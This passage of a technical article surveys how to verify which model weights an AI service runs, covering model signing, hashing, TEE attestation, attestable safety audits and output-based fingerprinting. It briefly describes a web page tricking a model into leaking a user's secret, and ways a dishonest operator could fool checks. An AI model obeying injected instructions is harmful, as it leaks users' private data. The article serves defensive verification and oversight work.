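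Private keys can also leak. OMS therefore supports Sigstore, a service that checks the signer's identity and issues a short-lived certificate, so the publisher has no long-term key to protect. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. The upload tool signed each model under the uploader's identity, and Sigstore recorded each signing in a public log.

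NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) names IBM and the AI company Cohere as other adopters. However, IBM's *Signature verification* calls model signing "an experimental feature" that may change in incompatible ways. Checking signatures is also mostly left to the user. In July 2026, Maruseac said that PyTorch, the most popular software for building and running models, might in future check signatures itself and block any model that fails from loading.

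These projects mainly help people who download models. Someone who uses a closed model over the internet never receives the file. The operator can publish a hash, but unless the hardware signs it, users have to trust that it came from the weights in use.

A signature can cover more than the hash. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signed claims about how a developer made a model or how it scored on a test. For example, a developer could sign a claim that the file with a particular hash passed a particular safety evaluation. The signature would show who made the claim and which file it was about, but not whether the evaluation was any good. The next version of OMS should keep all such claims in one file. Its contributors have considered putting each claim on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could then delete a line. An unfavourable test result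 could be removed this way.

### From the checkpoint to the GPU

The best time to take the first hash is as soon as training ends. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a malicious insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication, and if the model were signed only at publication, the altered file would pass the signature check. Gan and Ghodsi mention an insider attack in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's models.

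For safety testing, the most important hash is the hash of the file the evaluators load. Suppose a defective processor corrupted a few weights while writing the final checkpoint. The hash would match the corrupted file, but the test results would apply to that file too, because the evaluators tested those weights. The hash only has to show that the servers load the same file.

The operator should hash the file again after copying it to a data centre, and once more just before loading it into memory. If the file sits on a disk for a month after the check, the earlier hash is weak evidence of what the server eventually loads. The weights can also change inside the server, after the CPU hashes them and while it sends them to the GPU. Some systems load weights from storage directly into GPU memory, so the CPU cannot check them.

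Gan and Ghodsi's system, *Sentry*, hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive in its memory. It was up to 269 times as fast as their CPU-based method. It is designed to detect tampering that happens before the weights reach GPU memory, but not after.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, their hashes may not match the files' hashes, even if every weight is correct. Serving software often splits a layer across several GPUs or rearranges its weights for speed, which changes the order of the bytes. The operator then needs reference hashes for each layer, or for each GPU's share of the weights. *Sentry* can hash each layer separately. The OMS software doesn't do this yet, though its documentation lists it as a possible addition.

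A defective processor could also miscalculate a hash. This is much more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a problem, because an incorrect hash will almost never match the expected one. Hashing the file again on another machine would show which result is right.

### A converted model has a new hash

Converting a model to a lower-precision number format changes the hash of every file that contains weights. Even a tiny change to a file produces an unrelated hash, so comparing the new hashes with the originals can't distinguish a correct conversion from a malicious change.

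The simplest solution is to convert the model first and evaluate the converted file. Its hash then identifies the model the developers tested. A company that serves the model in several formats would have to evaluate each one, which may be expensive.

The alternative is to verify the conversion. Rounding to bfloat16 applies a fixed rule to each weight separately, so two healthy machines should produce identical files from the same original. If a second machine repeats the conversion and gets the same hash, the operator can rule out most hardware errors and any tampering on the first machine. More elaborate methods are harder to repeat exactly. Some run sample texts through the model to decide how to round its weights, and the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers.

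The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model again after every conversion and linking the new signature to the original. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed record with the hashes of both versions, the conversion method and the largest error in each layer. The proposal is a draft that one company submitted to the organization that sets internet standards, which has not adopted it.

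Even a perfectly verified conversion shows only where the new weights came from. The developers still need evidence that rounding did not change the behaviour their safety evaluation measured. Small errors in each layer make a large change in behaviour less likely, but don't rule it out. Someone who wants to rely on the original evaluation could at least rerun its most important parts on the converted model.

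Some serving software converts the weights while loading them. The file on disk then has the right hash, but the GPU holds different numbers. An operator who checks only the file would miss the difference.

### Rereading the weights during service

A bit in the weights can also flip in memory after a server has loaded them, and ECC does not catch every flip. An operator can look for such changes by periodically rehashing the weights in memory and comparing the results with the reference hashes.

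The GPU has to read every weight once, so the shortest possible time for a pass is

size of the weights / memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory and can read about 8,000 GB per second. Even if weights filled the memory, the GPU could read them all in about 0.036 seconds. Checking a model spread over many GPUs takes no longer, because each GPU can check its own share at the same time. In most models without separate experts, the GPU reads all the weights every time it generates a token, so a check reads about as much data as generating one more token.

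The actual time depends on how fast the GPU can compute the hash. Spoczynski and Melara designed their GPU software to take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under 0.3 seconds for 288 GB. If the operator is worried only about accidental corruption, a simple checksum would be faster and almost as good. The table uses the minimum of 0.036 seconds and assumes that a replica answers one request per second.

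| Time between passes | Share of the GPU's reading time | Average time before the next pass finds a flipped weight | Answers given in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.06% | 30 seconds | 30 |
| 1 hour | 0.001% | 30 minutes | 1,800 |
| 1 day | 0.00004% | 12 hours | 43,200 |

Hashing the weights every hour would use very little computing, even if each pass took ten times the minimum. But if a bit in the weights flips just after a pass, it can affect answers until the next one, and even 30 seconds may be too long for an agent that can send payments.

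Hashing the weights again can't detect faults that leave the stored copy unchanged. If a bit flips on its way from memory to the arithmetic circuits, the GPU calculates with a wrong weight while the copy in memory remains correct. Faulty arithmetic circuits don't change the stored weights either. Hashing uses integer operations, so the GPU that ByteDance caught making errors in bfloat16 matrix multiplication could probably have computed every hash correctly.

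It is unclear how many operators, if any, reread their weights this way. OpenSSF has started a group on GPU-based integrity checks with Intel and Purdue University, where researchers developed the two systems described here, so shared tools may follow.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, received noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs that overlapped in time.

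| Bug | Began | Ended | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Fix released 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own services by 16 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

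The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic had set up for long texts of up to a million tokens. A routine change to how it distributed requests made this much more common from 29 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because a conversation that started on the wrong server was likely to stay there. The error was far rarer on other companies' platforms, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

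Anthropic doesn't say whether the long-text servers held the same weights as the others. A hash check would probably have passed either way, because requests went to the wrong servers but each server had the file it was supposed to have.

The misconfiguration affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused the model to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters before each new release.

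The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Claude computed the probabilities of the next token in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. The numbers 0.4001 and 0.4004 are different in 32 bits but round to the same bfloat16 value. Different parts of the program could therefore get different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the program dropped that token. Anthropic had found this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

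In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The engineers replaced it with an exact method and moved some of the calculations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

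### Software faults that looked like hardware faults

The compiler bug behaved a lot like a defective chip. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's engineers had seen similar behaviour in defective GPUs.

But the evidence points clearly to software. Each problem began with or grew after a change Anthropic had made, and the company fixed it by correcting or reversing a change. Its engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the compiler bug on TPUs and gave correct results on CPUs. A defective device would affect only the requests that reached it, whereas these bugs could affect every server with the same software and settings. Anthropic blames "infrastructure bugs alone" and names no faulty hardware. The cause is least certain for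 Sonnet 4, because the engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on it, though they removed the new code there as well.

Anthropic checks new releases with benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries them on a small group of servers first, but these tests did not catch any of this in time. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the final answer can still be right. The evaluations were noisy, and the symptoms differed from one platform to another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

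The routing error would have been hard to find with a general benchmark anyway. If Anthropic had sent 1,000 test questions through its ordinary service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Failing all eight would have lowered Claude's score by at most 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone can move such a score by about three. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that answer users.

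These bugs affected far more requests than hardware faults probably do. In its worst hour, the routing error affected 160,000 of every million Sonnet 4 requests, though some of those may have received good answers. The earlier illustration for defective chips gave 62 wrong answers per million, based on a guess about how often such chips make an answer wrong. Even if that guess is 100 times too low, an operator investigating a sudden decline in quality should look at recent software changes first.

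### The same model in a changed product

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes another decline in quality, in spring 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The decline did not involve the servers' arithmetic or affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude's default amount of reasoning because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

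The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April to the text that Claude Code sends with every request. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April and now plans to run a wide range of evaluations for each model whenever it changes that text.

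None of the three changes required different weights. Testing the model through the API could have given the same results before and after the changes, even while people using Claude Code got worse answers. Safety tests could miss a change in the same way, for example if a company tested a model with one set of instructions and released it with another.

Operators can also hash instructions, settings and program code, since these are files. Maruseac expects OMS to cover the instruction files that agents use. Hashing the instructions would have revealed the extra one on answer length to anyone who compared the hashes. But a hash of the code that deleted Claude's reasoning would have matched the version that Anthropic meant to release, because that version contained the bug. A matching hash shows which bytes a machine read at one moment, but the machine can still miscalculate with them or run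 them in software that changes the answer.

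## Can hardware attest which model is running?

With attestation, the chip signs a statement containing the hash of a closed model's weights, so users have to trust the chip's maker instead of the company that serves the model.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks other software, even the operating system, from reading or changing it. Newer TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which can hold the software that serves a language model.

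### From a key in the chip to a hash of the weights

Each chip contains a secret signing key that its owner isn't supposed to be able to read. When a protected virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the software and settings it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The weights usually arrive later as separate files, so the measured software hashes them itself and passes the result to the chip. The chip then signs everything together:

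statement = Sign(measurement of the software, hash of the weights, nonce).

The nonce is a random number that the verifier chooses for each request. Without it, an operator could save a genuine statement, switch models and send the old statement to anyone who asked.

The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the measurement matches a trusted value and that the nonce is fresh, as Bicakci (2026) explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*. To identify the model, the verifier must also compare the hash of the weights with that of the evaluated model.

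The evidence about the weights is indirect. The maker's certificate shows that the chip is genuine, the chip's measurement identifies the software, and the software reports the hash. If someone wrote the software to report the expected hash without reading the weights, the chip would sign the false report. The verifier therefore has to know what the measured software does, either from its source code or from an auditor who has read it.

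A valid statement also doesn't show which machine answers the user. An operator could produce statements on a machine running the declared software and send the prompts to another. To prevent this, the protected software creates a new pair of keys when it starts and includes the public key in the signed statement. Users encrypt their prompts so that only the machine holding the private key can read them. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, use a version of this called attested TLS, which ties the ordinary encryption of an internet connection to the machine the user has checked.

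### Bringing the GPU inside

TEEs began in CPUs, but large language models mostly run on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and some later GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that lets a protected virtual machine use the GPU safely. Software in the virtual machine requests evidence of the GPU's identity and state. The GPU signs this evidence with its own key, and the software checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates. If the evidence is good, the virtual machine treats the GPU as part of the protected environment. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so the rest of the machine can't read the weights or prompts in transit.

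In Shiina and colleagues' server, a program checks that the GPU is in the production version of this mode, and the model server starts only if the check succeeds. The user doesn't examine the GPU's evidence, but the checking program is part of the measured software, so a user who trusts that software can rely on the program to reject a bad GPU.

A user's own software can also check the GPU. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a service for people whose computers can't run the small model in the company's journal app. The app sends data only after verifying the GPU's evidence, AMD's signature on the processor's report, and a fresh signed record of what the machine booted. It also refuses processors with outdated firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

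The protection slows the GPU by less than 7%, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026). Duddu and He's prototype and Shiina's each used a single H100, with models of at most 32 billion weights. The largest models need many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the overhead could be different.

### Tying a safety test to an answer

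An attested hash identifies the weights but doesn't show how they performed on a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the hash to the test results without requiring the developer to reveal its weights or the auditor to reveal its questions. A developer that saw the questions could train the model to answer them.

The developer and the auditor each check a statement from a newly started TEE, then encrypt their files for it. The software inside decrypts and hashes the model, the test program and the questions. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops the test program or the model from interfering with anything outside it. The chip then signs a record that links the hashes to the score, and the software publishes it in a public log. Each TEE creates its own keys, so the auditor has to upload the test again for every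 new TEE. That should make it hard for a developer to repeat the audit in secret until the score improves.

When the developer later serves the model from another TEE, the software there looks up the audit record and hashes the weights it receives. If the hash doesn't match the one in the record, the software stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with a signed record of the model, its audit score, the prompt and the answer. A user who receives a harmful answer could give this record to a regulator as evidence that an audited model produced the answer. The check also guards against mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

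Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that uses only CPUs. Memory was limited, so they compressed Llama 3.1 8B to four bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarizing and toxic requests. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on an unprotected GPU.

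| | Protected CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The protection itself reduced speed by only about 10%. The price per token roughly doubled, mainly because Amazon's enclaves needed a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU was a much bigger problem, since producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on the protected CPU and about eight minutes on the GPU. Inference on the protected CPU cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is for the ordinary four-core CPU.

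Schnabl and colleagues expected a protected GPU to bring the overhead down to about five times. The benchmarks that Duddu and He cite suggest the overhead is lower than that, at least for a model that fits on one GPU.

The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that one came from the other. As with any verified conversion, the record doesn't show that the two models behave alike, and faster hardware won't solve this problem. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the design can show the audit to be a valid approximation. Their results give reason for doubt, because the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one on general knowledge. However, much of that gap came from answers that the test program couldn't read, and the GPU version also handled longer texts.

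### Fixed digests and signed batches

Shiina and colleagues check the weights as part of CORDE, a system that records each time an AI service passes a user's data to someone else. The measured software contains a fixed list of hashes for the weight files, the tokenizer and the configuration. At startup, a loader downloads these files and compares their hashes with the list. The model server can load the model only if they all match.

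The list is part of the measured software, so a user who checks the measurement also checks which model the server will accept. However, the operator must publish a new measurement whenever it changes the model.

Recording disclosures in CORDE added 0.44% to the average time for 723 agent tasks. That figure excludes the weight check, which happens before the server takes any requests, and the paper doesn't report how long the check takes.

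Duddu and He's system lets several parties use a model on private data without showing the data to one another. It hashes the weights once at startup, which took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If each weight takes two bytes, that is roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At this speed, hashing CORDE's 32-billion-weight model would take about four minutes, and hashing a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about two hours, unless the software hashed its files in parallel.

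In this design, the chip signs the hash of the weights separately from the value that identifies the software. The operator can therefore switch models without changing the software, and the verifier has to check both values.

Duddu and He also sign a record for every answer. The record combines the hash of the weights with hashes of the instructions, the private inputs and the output. Having the hardware sign each record would be slow with many users, so the system can combine a batch of records into a hash tree and have the hardware sign only the root. It can also create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest to that key once, and use it to sign all later records.

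| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Hardware signatures | 0.02–0.18% |
| Signing key inside the TEE | 0.001–0.014% |

These percentages would be higher for an ordinary chatbot. This system uses a second model to screen each answer for private information, which adds several seconds and so makes signing a smaller share of the total time. In one of the tests, hashing and hardware signatures took 6 to 11 milliseconds per user. For an answer that takes two seconds, that would still be only 0.3–0.5%.

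### What companies offer now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the interfaces through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell access to models and found that none offered attested inference. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but neither extended the protection to its model service. Ansari expects the gap to close in two or three years and attributes it to the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists.

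Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning. When a user sends the reasoning back in a later request, the company can check that nobody has altered it. But the company, not the chip, makes this signature, and the signature doesn't prove which weights produced the reasoning.

Ansari puts signed certificates for individual outputs in a category that is typically five to ten years away. That looks too cautious as a technical forecast, because two research teams have already built working versions, though only for small models.

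The survey relied on company documents from 22 May 2026 and left out Microsoft's Azure as too similar to OpenAI's own service. The omission was significant because Shiina and colleagues list Azure among existing confidential services, and Bicakci says it runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. Bicakci adds that Microsoft publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software and the instructions.

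Since the survey's cut-off, OpenAI has begun testing a similar feature. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The pilot processes their data in "attested confidential environments" whose security outsiders can verify. Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, and Apple has described its own protected system, Private Cloud Compute.

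Smaller companies have gone further. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use TEEs to set themselves apart. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026.

Most of these companies sell privacy. A customer who wants to keep a prompt secret needs to know that the server software can't leak it, but doesn't necessarily need to know which weights are loaded. A service could therefore provide good attestation of its software without identifying the model. Attestation can help confirm a safety evaluation only if the signed statement covers the weights.

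The technology can also be used to protect weights from theft. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to hardware on an approved list. The standard could help control where a model runs, but the public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of signatures from real chips.

### Trusting the maker and the code

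Every verifier has to trust the company that made the chip. Anyone who obtained a signing key could produce valid statements about a model that wasn't running. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which signature to believe. But the developer's weights and the auditor's questions would then pass through several systems, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

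Researchers have broken some TEEs by tampering with the hardware, and manufacturers have generally replied that they didn't design TEEs to withstand physical attacks. This matters here because the company under suspicion may own the machines. Ansari rates none of the 20 methods in the survey, including attestation, as adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

A measurement is also useful only if outsiders can connect it to code they have examined. Miller explains that when the source code is public, anyone can build the program, hash it and compare the hash with the one the chip signed. If a public log keeps the signed statements, an auditor can check months later what was running on a particular day. Cohere plans to publish its whole serving system so that auditors can do this.

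The operator might publish one set of approved values for auditors and another for users. The journal app that jer and extro describe avoids this by including the approved values in its open-source code. The company can't change them without releasing a new version of the app, which everyone can see.

Attestation can reveal changes that a hash of the weights misses, because attestation also covers the software and can cover its settings. It could have shown outsiders that the settings on some of Anthropic's servers changed in August 2025, but not that the change was a mistake.

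### What can go wrong after startup

The chip measures the software at startup, and both 2026 designs check the weights only then. The table shows which problems the statement would reveal if the chip is secure and the measured software reports its hashes accurately.

| Problem | Does the startup statement reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The operator loads a different model | Yes, the hash of the weights is wrong |
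| A fault damages the weight file before loading | Yes, the hash of the weights is wrong |
| The operator changes the server software | Yes, the measurement is wrong |
| The approved software contains a bug | No |
| A weight changes in memory after the check | No |
| The chip makes errors in arithmetic | No |

If a bit flips in the weights an hour after startup and ECC misses it, the software will keep reporting the hash it calculated at startup. Duddu and He's system would attach that old hash to every later answer. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that the signature is new.

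The software could instead rehash the weights every hour, which takes little computing, and include the time of the latest check in its statement. The verifier could also be sure the checks were happening, because the measurement would cover the program that performs them. Neither of the 2026 designs does this.

Rehashing can't detect a genuine chip that computes wrongly. If a GPU has a fault in one of the circuits that multiply matrices, its signing key can still work, its certificate from NVIDIA can be valid and its memory can hold the right weights. The signed statement is then true, but some of the answers are wrong. A TEE keeps other programs from interfering with a calculation, but it doesn't correct a fault in the circuit that performs it.

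At Meta's defect rate, about 6% of 64-GPU replicas would contain a defective chip, and all of them could pass attestation. Bicakci writes that attestation certifies that the correct model processed the unmodified input, but not that the model made a good decision. If a chip is defective, the first part needs qualifying, because the server loaded the correct model but the chip may not have carried out the model's calculations correctly.

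The same problem could affect a safety audit. If the test ran on a defective GPU, the chip would sign the resulting score and the public log would link it permanently to the model's hash. Running the audit on a second machine would probably expose a large error, though small differences are normal when the software picks tokens at random. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between their three CPU runs to this randomness.

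Nobody appears to have tested attestation on a GPU known to be defective. Such a GPU would presumably pass, because nothing in the signed statement depends on whether the GPU multiplies correctly. But a fault that also affected the hashing or signing would most likely make the check fail.

### Checking the arithmetic inside the protected machine

Measured software could also run checksums on the GPU's matrix multiplications, or repeat some requests on another protected machine. A signed record for each answer would make these repeats easier to check, because it would specify the model and input to use and the output that the second machine has to reproduce.

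The two machines would have to return identical results when both are healthy. In CORDE's experiment, the server used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and it always picked the most likely token. Shiina and colleagues ran each of the 723 tasks once with their recording system and once without it. The final answers, the model's requests and its use of tools matched every time. This is good evidence that a protected GPU can give repeatable answers, although the tasks ran one at a time on a single type of GPU.

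Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that keeping all user data inside the TEE makes failures difficult to investigate. ByteDance's engineers find defective GPUs by replaying the work that went wrong, but an operator that can't read its users' prompts can't replay them on an ordinary test machine.

In a demonstration of CORDE with invented data, a malicious web page tricked a model into revealing a user's secret. An AI agent inside the protected environment read the saved conversation, traced the leak to the web page and sent the operator a report that left out the secret. CORDE recorded the report so that the user could see exactly what the operator had received. An operator could investigate a suspected hardware fault in a similar way, by replaying the request on a second protected machine and releasing only whether the results matched.

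## Can outputs show which model produced them?

Most people who use a closed model see its answers but never a signed statement from its hardware. Those answers carry some information about the weights, software and arithmetic that produced them. Anyone can compare the answers statistically with those of a reference copy. A checker who has the weights can also recompute the numbers behind an answer. The operator can attach a cryptographic proof of the computation, which gives the best evidence but takes far more computing.

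### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a standard statistical problem. A user sends the same prompts to a company's service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers. The test therefore measures how similar the answers are on average.

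The most effective measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the reference and the service is

average *k* within the reference + average *k* within the service − 2 × average *k* between the two.

Suppose that two reference answers agree in 20 positions on average, two answers from the service agree in 22, and a reference answer agrees with one from the service in 17. The distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. If both sources were the same, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The user can see how large a distance chance alone can produce by repeatedly pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and measuring the distance between them.

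In simulations, the researchers used 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 Wikipedia prompts, and allowed a 5% rate of false alarms. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had been compressed or watermarked (a watermark nudges the choice of words so that software can recognize the text later). It detected light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

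Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce fewer than one such result among the 31 services on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some services' answers differed from the reference as much as a different model's would, though a large difference did not always mean lower accuracy.

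Later audits have found similar problems. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, which found that some companies' tool use was only 61–72% similar to the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues, alongside a separate fingerprinting tool, to eight model configurations from three resellers that claim to offer access to well-known closed models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on competition maths and hard science questions.

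More sampling does not always reveal small changes. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (2025) draws about 100 answers per prompt from the reference model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the test still cannot reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original.

A closed model has no public reference copy, but a user can compare today's answers with ones saved earlier. Evaluators could save a few hundred answers on the day of a safety test and repeat the prompts every week to see whether the service had drifted since the test, at least on those prompts.

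### What a black-box test cannot tell apart

If the test finds a difference, it can't identify the cause. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof for changes that an operator makes while the model is running. Suppose the weights give a token the probability *P*, and the operator wants users to see it with probability *Q*. The serving software can add

ln(*Q*/*P*)

to the model's score for that token before choosing. If the model would say "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, adding 0.288 to the score for "yes" and subtracting 0.693 from the score for "no" changes the split to 80% and 20%. A second model whose own weights gave 80% and 20% would produce exactly the same pattern of answers. More sampling wouldn't help, because there is no difference to find.

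Camargo extends the argument to hidden instructions, retrieved documents and changes to the model's internal numbers, and the argument should apply to faults too. An auditor who sees that a service has become less careful can't tell from the answers alone whether the company compressed the weights, changed the instructions or has a defective GPU. For a safety evaluation, the change in behaviour matters more than its cause, but an engineer has to know the cause to fix the problem.

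*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a test does not certify that a model is being served faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A model could match the reference on encyclopedia text but differ on requests for help with a cyberattack.

### Testing each replica

The audits look for a change that affects the whole service, whereas a hardware fault usually affects one replica. In the agent experiment described earlier, a damaged weight raised the success rate of prompt injection from 31% to 43%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the number of test prompts needed on each side is

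*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.31 × 0.69 + 0.43 × 0.57] / (0.43 − 0.31)² ≈ 250.

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Those 250 prompts must all reach the faulty replica. If a service spreads requests evenly over 1,000 replicas and one is faulty, the average success rate rises only from 31% to 31.012%, and detecting that would take about 230 million prompts on each side. An outside auditor has little chance of finding such a fault, but an operator that can send prompts directly to each replica may be able to.

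The operator could measure the normal rate once, precisely, and then test each replica against it, which would take only about 120 prompts per replica. But at the 5% significance level, a check of 1,000 healthy replicas would raise about 50 false alarms. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about one false alarm per round and takes about 260 prompts per replica, or 260,000 in total. If each prompt used 10,000 tokens at three dollars per million, a round would cost about $7,800. An operator of that size could afford to run one every week.

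This works for a fault that affects every answer, as a wrong weight in memory can, but it is a poor way to find a chip that occasionally miscalculates. If a fault spoils one answer in 1,000, a test of 250 answers has only a 22% chance of including a spoiled one, and one bad answer wouldn't noticeably change the average. The 12-point rise came from a hand-picked fault, so a typical one would probably take more prompts to find.

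### Fingerprints of the model's numbers

A checker who has the weights can examine the numbers behind each answer. This is faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the finished text and can process all its tokens in parallel.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records numbers from the last hidden layer, which the model uses to compute next-token probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, this layer has 4,096 numbers per token. Every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest, because these are the most stable. A number close to zero is often the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny rounding error can change it completely.

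Saving each number with its position would take 768 bytes. The server instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and saves its coefficients, which takes 258 bytes, including a number needed for decoding. The checker finds the 128 largest numbers in its own computation and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If a position was also on the server's list, the polynomial returns the server's value. Otherwise, it returns an unrelated number.

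TOPLOC has to tolerate ordinary rounding differences. For bfloat16, it accepts the record if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and, where the exponents match, the fraction parts differ by a mean of at most 10 steps and a median of at most 8. Across several GPU types and attention implementations, honest runs differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using another model changed at least 125.

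Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they set the thresholds after seeing the results, so the figure is weak evidence about hardware they didn't try. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model was small, and they acknowledge that slight fine-tuning would be hard to detect. A dishonest operator could also write the answer with a cheap model and then run it through the expensive one to produce a valid record.

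### Replaying the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues address that kind of cheating by also checking how the server chose each token. Many systems add random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the server and the checker share the seed that generates the noise, they should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose the server's total is 5.10 for token A and 5.09 for token B, so it picks A. Because of rounding, the checker gets 5.08 for A and 5.09 for B, so it would have picked B. The checker records the gap between its own two totals, which is 0.01. If a different model had picked a token for which the checker's total was 3.50, the gap would be 1.59. Token-DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the normal range for machines running the claimed model correctly. To measure that range, the researchers collected about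 a million tokens from each of several configurations with different GPUs and ways of splitting the model.

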